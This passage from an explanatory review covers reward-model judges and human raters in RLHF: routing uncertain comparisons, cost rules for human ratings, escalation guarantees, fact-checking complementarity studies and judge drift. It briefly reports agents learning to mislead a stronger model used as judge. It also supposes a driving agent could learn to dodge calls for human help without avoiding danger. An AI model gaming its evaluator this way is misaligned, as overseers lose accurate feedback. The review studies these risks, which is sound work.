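| | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
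| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved most of the gain from sending all of them. It took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 for sending every pair and 107 for using the small judge alone. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the share of pairs sent slightly understates the time the method needs. Even so, sending the most uncertain 9.2% was faster and more accurate than sending a random 24.1%.

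The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the scores to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, the chatbot's win rate was 28.1% with the small judge alone and 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1. When a similar number of randomly chosen pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, it was 28.5%. One chatbot trained with a smaller share of random pairs reached 26.5%, which is worse than with the small judge alone. Since using a better judge on some pairs shouldn't make training worse, differences of a point or two may be chance.

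*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes a variation for developers who have several judges but no clearly stronger one. Its system picks one judge for each pair of replies. It first learns from existing human preferences which judge tends to be right about which kind of pair, then adjusts its choices during training. It sometimes tries a judge whose reliability it can't yet estimate well, so that an early mistake doesn't become permanent. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained with the best single judge or with a combination of judges.

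Asking another model helps less when the right answer depends on what people want, a drawback that mostly doesn't show up in these benchmarks. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of pairs to another model raised accuracy from 54.2% to 78.3% on code and from 59.5% to 83.5% on maths, where reasoning can find the right answer, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% on ordinary chat. On RewardBench's chat questions, DeepSeek-R1 by itself scored 95.5%, slightly below the small judge's 95.8%. Newer models would probably score higher, but better reasoning doesn't reveal what a particular group of people wants.

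If people don't judge the uncertain cases, the developer also learns nothing new about what people want. If the judge is trained on the stronger model's verdicts, it learns that model's preferences, including any errors the two share. An agent may also learn to mislead the stronger model, as Liu and colleagues' agents did with GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues themselves suggest sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators and adding their answers to the judge's training data.

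### When is a human rating worth its cost?

Sending a case to human raters instead of accepting the judge's score is called a hand-back here. To decide whether it's worthwhile, let a be the judge's chance of being wrong about the case and b the person's. If a mistake costs M and a rating costs c, the expected costs are

- keep the judge's verdict: a × M
- hand the case back: b × M + c

Handing back is cheaper when

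(a − b) × M > c

Suppose a mistake costs 1, a human rating costs 0.05 and the person is wrong 15% of the time. If the judge is wrong 30% of the time, a rating saves 0.15 on average, which is more than it costs, so the developer should give the case to a person. If the judge is wrong 18% of the time, a rating saves only 0.03, which is less than it costs, so the developer should keep the judge's verdict. The two options break even when the judge is wrong 20% of the time.

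For yes-or-no verdicts, a calibrated score directly gives the judge's chance of error, since a score of 0.70 means a 30% chance that a thumbs up is wrong. A person's chance of error is harder to know and also varies from case to case. On a contentious question, the judge might be wrong 45% of the time and a person 42%. The judge is very unsure, but a human rating would lower the chance of error by only 3 percentage points, so paying for one would waste money. A developer who selects cases for human rating only because their scores are nearest 0.5 will pay for many such ratings.

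Peale and colleagues add the option of giving no verdict. In training, that could mean leaving the reply out of the update. If the loss from leaving it out is 0.25, that's the best choice for the contentious case, because the loss is 0.45 for keeping the judge's verdict and 0.47 for handing the case back to people. Their analysis assumes that the expert is at least as good as the model on every case, which may not be true of human raters.

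*Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project that built a very large set of comparisons for training judges, reports that each human-annotated pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. If people are 15 percentage points more accurate than the judge, a $0.10 rating is worth buying when a mistake costs more than $0.67, and a $0.70 rating when a mistake costs more than $4.67. One wrong score among millions probably costs less than that, so by this rule alone, developers would give people few training cases to rate.

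But the rule leaves out the rating's value for later cases. Suppose adding it to the judge's training data lowers the judge's error by 0.1 percentage points on 50 similar cases. With a loss of 1 per mistake, that saves another 0.05. The total saving is then 0.08, so even the case with an 18% judge error is worth handing back. Ratings are therefore more valuable for situations that will come up often, which in reinforcement learning are the ones the agent is moving towards.

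Mistakes in one direction can also do more harm than mistakes in the other. Earlier evidence weakly suggested that rewarding a failure does more damage than missing a success. If wrongly approving a reply carries a loss of 5, the judge with an 18% error should hand back replies it is about to approve, because getting a rating lowers the expected loss by 0.15.

A developer with a fixed budget for ratings can rank the cases by (a − b) × M and send as many as the budget allows to human raters, starting from the top. This doesn't require setting a threshold.

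### Training the sending rule

Estimating both error rates for every case is difficult, so some systems learn the decision itself. This is called learning to defer. A second model, the router, outputs a probability g of handing the case back, and training lowers the average of

g × (person's mistake × M + c) + (1 − g) × (judge's mistake × M)

where each mistake is 1 or 0. With the costs from before:

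| Judge | Person | Cost of keeping | Cost of handing back | Training pushes g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1 | 0.05 | up |
| right | right | 0 | 0.05 | down |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 1.05 | down |
| right | wrong | 0 | 1.05 | down |

The router therefore learns to send people only the kinds of case where they correct the judge often enough to justify the cost. Its training data is expensive because each example needs the judge's verdict, an ordinary person's rating and an answer the developer trusts more than either.

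Peale and colleagues compared their method with a router trained to predict how much error the expert would remove. The router did about as well or better while the measure of error stayed the same. When they changed the measure without retraining, the router got worse, while their method adapted. A developer who expects to keep changing what counts as a serious mistake might therefore prefer their method, which estimates error explicitly, to a trained router.

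### A gating agent that learns when to call a person

When an agent acts over many steps, the decision to call a person has to come before something goes wrong. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, trained a separate gating agent to make this decision in a driving simulator. To show why uncertainty isn't enough, they describe a moment when a car was pointing in a dangerous direction but an uncertainty detector was unlikely to call for help. They explain that dangerous places can stop looking unfamiliar after a few visits.

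The gating agent learns from two kinds of human feedback:

1. When it calls, the person gives a thumbs up or down on whether the situation needed help.
2. The person takes over for a few steps and then says whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one.

A reward model learns from the second kind of feedback. The gating agent's reward is the sum of this model's output and the thumbs up or down, and the agent calls a person whenever the expected long-term reward is higher for calling than for not calling. The driving agent gets −1 for the step just before each call and 0 for its other steps. It doesn't copy the person's driving, which may be poor.

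College students who were new to the simulator acted as the helpers, and the researchers added random control delays to make their job harder.

| Who or what decides when the person takes over | Steps needing human attention, out of 20,000 | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|
| The person, watching all the time (RLIF, an earlier method) | 20,000 | 19% |
| Uncertainty detector | 17,300 | 0% |
| Model that imitates people's interventions | 9,400 | 0% |
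| Gating agent | 7,900 | 40% |

These methods also differ in how the driving agent learns, so the table makes the calling rule look more important than it is. A fairer test on simulated robots, with programs in place of people, changed only that rule. Replacing the gating agent with an uncertainty detector lowered the average score from 94 to 81 on one robot, from 118 to 18 on another and from 87 to 22 on a third.

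A success rate of 40% is still poor, and the driving results come from only three runs per method. People give a thumbs up or down only after a call, so if the gating agent fails to call in a dangerous situation, nobody marks that as a mistake, and only the reward model can discourage it. The driving agent loses points for being in situations where the gating agent calls, so it could learn to avoid the calls without avoiding the danger. Xue and colleagues don't report that this happened.

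### Dividing the labels between people and AI

Developers face the same choice when they build the judge's training set, since people can label some comparisons and an AI model the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an earlier system for this, HyPER, by Miranda and colleagues. HyPER predicts how good a judge trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels would be, and chooses the mixture with the best prediction. Because it evaluates the labels as a set, it can avoid paying for ten human ratings that would all give the judge the same information. HyPER's experiments covered training judges and picking the best of several replies, but not training an agent with reinforcement learning.

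*Who Should We Listen to More?* also examines whose preferences the labels represent. It uses limited human feedback for selected comparisons and AI labels for the rest, then measures how well the result serves different kinds of people. A mix of human and AI labels that is accurate on average could still serve a minority badly if the AI labels mostly reflect the majority's preferences.

People can also be asked either for the correct answer or for which of two AI-generated answers is better. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to split a fixed budget between these two kinds of question. Their method learns the split from the data, and they prove that with enough data its estimates are as precise as possible.

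*Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that a judge can improve a lot even if people check only a small share of its training data. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and software curated tens of millions more. At the quoted prices, the human verification would have cost at most $350,000. A judge with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 290,000 of the curated pairs, beat the best earlier open judge, which had 70 billion. The project's report attributes most of the gains to the human effort.

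### Escalating with a guaranteed rate of agreement

A developer may want a guarantee about the cases that people never see. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers one for prompted judges that compare two replies. Each case starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one whenever the current model isn't confident enough. If the last model isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

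The promise depends on how they set the confidence thresholds. Suppose the developer wants the judge to agree with people at least 90% of the time:

1. Collect a few hundred cases with human labels. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
2. Start with a very strict threshold and count the disagreements among the cases above it.
3. Check whether so few disagreements would be unlikely if the true rate were 10%.
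4. If so, relax the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop when the check fails, and use the last threshold that passed.

With 100 cases above the threshold, five disagreements pass the check because five or fewer would occur only 5.8% of the time if the true disagreement rate were 10%. Six disagreements fail because six or fewer would occur 11.7% of the time, which is more than the 10% risk that Jung and colleagues allow.

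They also needed a better measure of confidence, since GPT-4's own probabilities greatly overstated how often people would agree with its verdicts. They asked each model for its verdict up to five times, each time showing it examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaged the results. On one dataset, this cut the typical gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 percentage points to about 10.

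On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the three-model system judged 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. Simply choosing a threshold that reached 85% on the labelled cases met the target in only a little over half the trials. The procedure works with any judge, and these models are old, so a developer today could probably cover more cases.

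People may not be able to settle the remaining 37% of cases, which would be the natural ones to hand back. In a test with a 90% target, Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per case. On average, 81.5% of people chose the majority answer on the cases the system declined to judge, compared with 90.2% on the cases it judged. Coin tosses would give 75% with three people and 69% with five, so people were fairly divided on many of the leftover cases. Under the cost rule, some of those aren't worth handing back.

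This guarantee has the same limits as the conformal guarantees in the previous section. It still held when the labelled replies and the test replies came from different chatbots. The paper doesn't try it on an agent trained to get high scores from the judge, which would be a much harder test.

### Cases where the judge is sure and wrong

Any rule that sends cases to people according to the judge's own uncertainty misses those where the judge is confident but wrong. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 replies, and the developer hands the 1,000 the judge is least sure of to people who are wrong 15% of the time. Those people will get about 150 wrong, and any errors the judge made in the other 9,000 will remain.

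| | Replies | Judge's mistakes | Mistakes after hand-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unsure | 1,000 | 300 | 150 |
| Judge sure | 9,000 | 270 | 270 |

The judge is wrong about only 3% of the replies it is sure of, but those errors make up 64% of the remaining mistakes. Handing more of these replies back to people wouldn't help, because people are wrong about them more often than the judge overall. The developer needs to find the particular kinds of reply that the judge is sure of but usually gets wrong.

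Training makes these mistakes more common. Suppose the judge confidently overrates one kind of reply, such as the needless goodbyes of Meta's chatbot, and 1% of the agent's replies are of that kind. If training raises that share to 30%, the rule still sends none of those replies to a stronger model or a person.

Retraining the judge on the returned cases doesn't solve this either, because the new ratings all concern replies it was unsure about. It can become more accurate on those while still making the same confident mistakes, and the developer could easily mistake this for general improvement.

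A learned router can do better, but only if its training examples include cases on which the judge was confident. It could then learn, for instance, that people often overrule the judge on goodbyes, whatever the judge's score. Jung and colleagues' guarantee limits the overall rate of confident mistakes because people label a sample of cases before anyone knows which ones the judge will be sure about. Both methods need human ratings of cases that no detector selected. A developer can get these by having people rate a random sample.

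## Do people judge the returned cases better?

Returning cases to people is worthwhile only if they judge those cases more accurately than the learned judge does. They may not, since cases that are hard for the judge may well be hard for people too. The two main studies got different results. In a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, people were clearly more accurate than the AI on cases where its confidence was low. In a larger study of eight safety-related tasks, people could have corrected many of the AI's mistakes, but no method reliably identified the cases where they would do so.

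The AI raters in both studies were language models that worked out an answer to a question, and every question had a reference answer. Neither study used a judge trained on thumbs up and thumbs down. The studies are therefore good evidence of how people behave when they check an AI's verdicts, but weaker evidence of how often people would judge better than a learned judge.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

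*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from replies Google's chatbot gave to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks that people had written out step by step. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and reached a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Software then discarded badly formatted attempts, leaving about 33 on average. The AI's rating was the most common verdict among these, and its confidence was the share of them that reached that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 attempts found a sentence accurate, the confidence would be 0.61.

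The team recruited 475 human raters through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and did not select them for skill at fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence got about 5.5 ratings, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7%. The table's figures for confident cases follow from the other two rows.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Human majority correct |
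|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the 280 uncertain sentences. Using their verdicts for those and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, significantly better than the AI alone.

At $15 an hour, each extra correct label cost about $30. Rating 280 sentences 5.5 times each takes 1,540 ratings, or about 61 hours of work at the raters' pace of 25.2 ratings an hour. This produced about 30 more correct labels, so each one took about two hours. By the previous section's cost rule, the ratings are worth buying only if a wrong label costs more than $30, as it might in a test that decides whether to release a model.

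About 205 wrong labels remained, and about 125 of them were on sentences where the AI was confident.

### What raters should see

Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of AI help, each with its own group of raters. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the ten groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 |
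|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw everything did best when the AI was right and much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance, where people accept the AI's mistakes that they would have avoided alone. On cases the AI is unsure about, its verdict is wrong four times in ten, so over-reliance cancels most of the benefit. Quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because raters still had to decide what the evidence meant.

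Raters over-relied on the AI despite warnings in several places on their screens that it could mislead them. Doubling the pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy didn't reduce this over-reliance. Another group saw the AI argue for both verdicts, as in a debate, and did no better than people without help. These raters had a lot of text to read and may have ignored it.

The team then collected enough ratings from people shown search results and quotations to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Raters with this help were slower, at 14.8 ratings an hour. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, the work would take about 104 hours and yield about 67 more correct labels than the AI alone, or about an hour and a half per additional correct label. The help was therefore worth the extra time.

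### Practice changed the result

Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since the follow-up was open to people who had already taken part. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters without help were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the earlier group.

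With these more practised raters, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Combining the AI with unaided people gave 90.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% when people saw quotations. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now clearly lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it long after it has stopped helping. The easiest way to notice is to leave some raters without help and compare the two groups from time to time. The later round is also a good reason to keep the same raters, because practice alone raised accuracy nearly as much as quotations had.

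### Eight safety tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked whether combining people and AI would work as well on a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions in eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deceptive messages, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, checking facts about different cultures and guessing which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

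The table compares unaided people with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two main AI models in the study.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI on 65.3%. A perfect chooser, which picks the correct answer whenever either side has it, would reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. A real rule for choosing has to find the 12.7% without also handing over the 15.5% where people would replace a right answer with a wrong one:

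accuracy of the combination = AI's accuracy + corrections gained − right answers lost

Sending a random half of the questions to people would gain about 6.4 points and lose about 7.8, so it would be worse than using the AI alone.

If people and the AI made mistakes independently, people would be right on 62.5% of the AI's errors, or 21.7% of all questions. The real share of all questions is 12.7%, because people and the AI tend to fail on the same ones. People's errors still correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini 3 Flash's (0.60), so a human rating adds more than a second model's opinion if one knows when to use it.

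Shi and colleagues tried to learn when to use it in 260 set-ups that varied in task, AI model, confidence measure and the help raters got. For each set-up, they took whichever rule did best on the test questions. Choosing rules this way makes the results look better than they would be in practice, but the average was still 0.3 points below using only the better of the two sources.

That is a demanding comparison, because a developer may not know in advance whether people or the AI will be better at a given task. Always using Sonnet gave 67.0% accuracy on the test questions, and the best rule for combining it with unaided people gave 68.0%. The gain was statistically significant, but choosing perfectly between them would have given 79.1%.

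### Fewer corrections with AI help

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order without confidence figures, to discourage raters from defaulting to the model's top answer. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

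The table shows how often people were right on questions that the model got wrong.

| Model | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, offering possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini, breaking up the question | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The damage is hard to see in overall accuracy. With Sonnet's help, people gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of questions it got right and lost 16.1 points on the rest. Weighted by share of questions, that is a gain of 4.8 points and a loss of 5.6, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. With Gemini's help, it rose to 64.5%. A developer who looked only at that increase would conclude that the help worked, even though people had become much less useful as a check on the AI.

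Showing raters the right answer didn't help much. On the deception task, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. On the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself, so raters mostly reviewed its work, even though its approach was meant to leave the hard parts to people.

The comparison has weaknesses. The team has no record of randomly assigning raters to conditions. The assistants also lacked web search, while the models they were compared with could search on two of the tasks, so raters sometimes saw different mistakes from those in the comparison. But the results fit Jain and colleagues' finding that an AI's verdict pulls people towards its errors, and Shi and colleagues suggest returning to evidence without verdicts.

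### Why the results differ

Rishub Jain was joint first author of the DeepMind study and also led the later one, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a third study that he led, helps explain it. The study combined people with GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from reading comprehension to graduate-level science. The combination was right 69.3% of the time and the AI alone 68.9%. On the test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%, the reverse of the DeepMind result.

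The confidence signal is part of the explanation. DeepMind's came from about 33 complete attempts to check each sentence, and it tracked accuracy fairly well. Xu and colleagues averaged the confidence that GPT-5-mini reported over 20 answers. The average was similar whether the model was right or wrong, and on the deception tasks it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. In Shi and colleagues' study, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, which is useful but far from reliable. Rescaling improved the scores' calibration but did not make them much better at identifying errors.

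Even a good confidence signal shows only where the AI is unreliable, and people may be even less reliable there. Almost anyone can look up whether a sentence about lakes is true, but on a set of graduate-level science questions, Xu and colleagues' raters were right 44.3% of the time and the AI 68.2%. If the AI is unsure about such a question, asking someone without training in the subject makes little sense.

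The AI's and people's errors also overlapped less in the fact-checking study. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on the 280 uncertain sentences than on the full set, while people's was only 9 points lower. In Shi and colleagues' deception and robot-safety tasks, the AI often made its mistakes with full confidence. A rule based on agreement among the model's answers and another based on the content of the question both missed about 59% of the corrections people could have made on those tasks, compared with only 3–4% on the other five datasets.

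The choice of threshold probably matters less. Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it worked best on the same sentences they used to report the result, which exaggerates the gain somewhat. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and similar thresholds worked best with new ratings of the same sentences. Shi and colleagues ran a fairer test by setting their thresholds on separate training questions. But they then reported whichever rule had turned out best for each set-up, so the fairer test can't explain much of their disappointing average.

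Choosing cases by type might work better. On robot tasks with clearly specified actions, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, but they also refused 15 safe ones that it accepted. Asking people whenever Sonnet accepted such an instruction would have gained a net 33 correct verdicts. With Gemini, the same rule would have gained only six, so such a rule has to fit the particular AI. It also has to fit the task. Shi and colleagues had a language model use patterns from Xu and colleagues' study to choose between people and AI. On average, this did about a point worse than using the AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

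### What carries over to learned judges

The formula for corrections gained and right answers lost applies to any judge, but the confidence signals are harder to use with a conventional learned judge. A language model can check a sentence 33 times and reach different verdicts, whereas a conventional learned judge gives the same reply the same score every time. Its developer would need one of the detectors described earlier, such as a set of judges or a measure of distance from the rated cases, and would have to test whether people do better on the cases the detector flags.

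Learned judging also differs from fact-checking because people's own verdicts define the right answer, whereas a sentence about fertiliser is accurate or not whatever the raters believe. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about what people prefer. This makes hand-backs more promising for learned judges than the fact-checking figures suggest, as long as the developer asks the people whose preferences matter.

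People would probably over-rely on a learned judge just as much, since over-reliance is a fact about people. One of DeepMind's groups saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence, which is close to the information in a learned judge's score. That group also did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Raters who handle returned cases should therefore not see the judge's score. If they copy a mistaken score, their ratings go back into the training data as apparent human confirmation of the mistake.

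### Whom to ask

Ordinary paid raters are a reasonable choice when a careful person with a search engine can settle the question. When the answer depends on specialist training, hiring a specialist may cost less than it seems. DeepMind used 5.5 crowd ratings per sentence, so a developer could pay up to 5.5 times as much for a single specialist rating without spending more. Jain and colleagues' study can't show how much better specialists would do, because trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers. Xu and colleagues think their results could be very different with experts.

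For matters of personal preference, neither a crowd nor an expert can easily replace the user. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, users had talked to a chatbot and chosen the better of two replies. Outsiders who saw the same two replies matched the user's choice on 46% of the test questions, which is about chance. Sonnet matched it on 53%. The outsiders didn't see the earlier conversation, which may explain much of the failure. A developer who sends returned cases to raters without the context could get equally uninformative answers.

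Users' verdicts have the drawbacks described earlier, so it makes sense to send users only the cases where the judge is unsure whether a reply suited them.

All of these people have habits that a judge can learn. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that raters who are tired or struggle to evaluate a reply may favour the longer one. Returned cases are likely to be harder than average, so raters could do this more often with them.

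### How many people to ask

The table shows how often a majority is right if raters make mistakes independently.

| Chance that one rater is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% |

Extra raters help a lot when most people can get the answer, help little when the question divides people, and make things worse when most people are wrong. Real raters also share mistakes. If all sentences were equally hard, five independent raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. In DeepMind's first round, the majority was right on 80.6% of sentences, or 84.7% according to the appendix.

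Shi and colleagues' data show the same contrast between tasks. On the cultural questions, a single rater was right 60% of the time, and the joint verdict of three raters was right 71% of the time. When guessing which reply a user preferred, three raters did no better than one.

One compromise is to ask two people and bring in a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same yes-or-no verdict as asking all three. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the first two disagree on 42% of cases, so each case needs 2.42 ratings on average instead of three.

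Any comparison between groups of raters has to use the same number of ratings per question for each group. On one task, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven ratings per question from unaided people and about three from people with AI help. The larger panels made unaided people look better, enough to reverse the apparent effect of the help.

### What to do when raters disagree

A rule that returns the cases an AI is unsure about will tend to pick ones on which people disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that models were less certain about questions that divided people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with a person's label much less often when two other people had labelled the text differently from each other.

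Disagreement is common even on ordinary material. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. Highly educated annotators disagree too. In *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), three annotators with at least a master's degree judged how AI agents handled conflicting information. Their agreement was 76% on one question and 85% on another, though the sample was chosen to include many hard cases.

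Disagreement sometimes comes from the question being asked. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an AI judge to label what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user disputed it. With four possible labels, the judge matched the human verdict on only 45% of the cases where two people agreed. Merging the labels into two, for whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, raised the match to 85%. If raters keep disagreeing about one kind of case, simpler labels or clearer instructions may help more than another round of ratings.

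If the dispute is about a fact, a developer can look for better evidence or ask a specialist. If it is about taste, the developer should train the judge on all the ratings, not just the majority verdict.

Disagreement can also follow a pattern. Suppose 60% of users choose the shorter of two replies nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose it one time in ten. Overall, people choose the shorter reply 58% of the time. A judge that uses only this overall rate can predict at most 58% of choices, while one that also uses each user's group can predict 90%. Shen, Yao and colleagues prove more generally in *MiCRo* that when preferences come from a mixture of different groups, a single judge trained on comparisons has an error that it can't eliminate. More ratings won't fix this unless they also record who gave them, so that the judge can learn to score the same reply differently for different users.

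## How can a drifting judge be noticed and corrected?

A judge that agreed with people last month can start to disagree with them even though the judge itself hasn't changed. The agent may have begun to behave in ways that nobody has rated. The users may have changed, or may want different things. Or the ratings may have measured the wrong thing from the start, and the harm has only now become noticeable. New ratings fix the first problem and usually the second, but they help with the third only if the developer also changes the question, the evidence that raters see or the raters themselves.

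### When the agent has moved on

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the first cause by using maths problems with known answers, so changes in what people want could not affect the results. The judges had to pick the correct answer from two. Some answers came from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and others from mostly newer models that solved 42–50%. The team trained three models as judges, each by three methods. All nine judges that learned from the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

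Retraining judges on newer answers raised their accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers also did better on those than on the old ones, so the newer answers weren't simply harder to judge. A developer may be able to update an old judge instead of training a new one from scratch. When the team gave three old judges further training on new answers, two came within a point of judges trained only on the new answers.

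In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges also did worse on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training, by up to 10 points. So a judge can go out of date when users ask about new things, even if the agent stays the same.

### When people change

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked roughly 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions within two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The team also trained models on each person's answers from one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable people, the models' errors grew with time in three of the four tests.

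It's hard to know which of these changes a judge should follow. Many participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or just been tired. As Keswani and colleagues point out, we can't tell which from their choices alone, so a developer who always trains on the latest answers is making a value judgment, perhaps without noticing.

People's opinions of a chatbot also change as they get used to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions acted like a warm friend, and others were cool and formal. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference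 was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the two at any stage.

A judge that learns from first impressions would therefore overrate warmth for regular users, and ratings from regular users would correct this. But asking people how engaging a conversation was, even repeatedly, can't reveal two other results. People's sadness when conversations ended grew over the four weeks, faster with the warm versions, and there was no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

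If people's wishes have changed, a judge trained on their old ratings can be wrong. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a remedy that gives each rating exponentially less weight as it ages. With a half-life of three months, for example, a rating from six months ago counts a quarter as much as one from today. In the work the paper describes, standard DPO got worse as preferences drifted, while the version that discounts old ratings had a proven limit on its losses.

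Discounting older comparisons is probably a mistake when only the agent has changed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, retraining the judge and training the agent in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). A larger judge with fixed preferences stood in for people. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. A developer therefore needs to know why a judge went wrong before refreshing it.

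### Telling the causes apart

One way to find out is to have people rate some old cases again, mixed in with new ones.

| Cause | People's new ratings of old cases | Judge's verdicts on new cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves differently | Match the old ratings | Often differ from people's | Rate the new behaviour and keep the old ratings |
| People or their wishes have changed | Differ from the old ratings | Often differ from people's | Collect new ratings and discount the old |
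| The ratings measured the wrong thing | Match the old ratings | Match people's | Change the question, the evidence or the raters |

People often contradict themselves within days, so "match" here can't mean perfect agreement. The developer needs a baseline, such as how often raters change their minds about a case they saw last week. It also helps to ask some of the original raters, because a new group might disagree with the old one even if nobody has changed their mind.

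The problem in the last row is the hardest to detect because the judge predicts the ratings correctly. Detecting it takes someone who knows more than the raters did, such as a fact-checker, a user who reports a week later how things turned out, or a person with a second camera angle on a robot hand that seems to be holding an object but isn't.

### A worked audit

An audit sample is a random set of cases that the developer has people rate to check the judge. Suppose the judge passes 82% of an agent's 100,000 responses, and people rate a random 400 of them.

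| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 280 | 48 | 328 |
| Judge fails | 16 | 56 | 72 |
| Total | 296 | 104 | 400 |

People failed 12% of the sample that the judge had passed and passed 4% that it had failed. The judge's pass rate is therefore 8 points too high:

corrected rate = 0.82 − (0.12 − 0.04) = 0.74

This method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the margin of error for it. With n audited cases and N others, the 95% margin is

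1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N)

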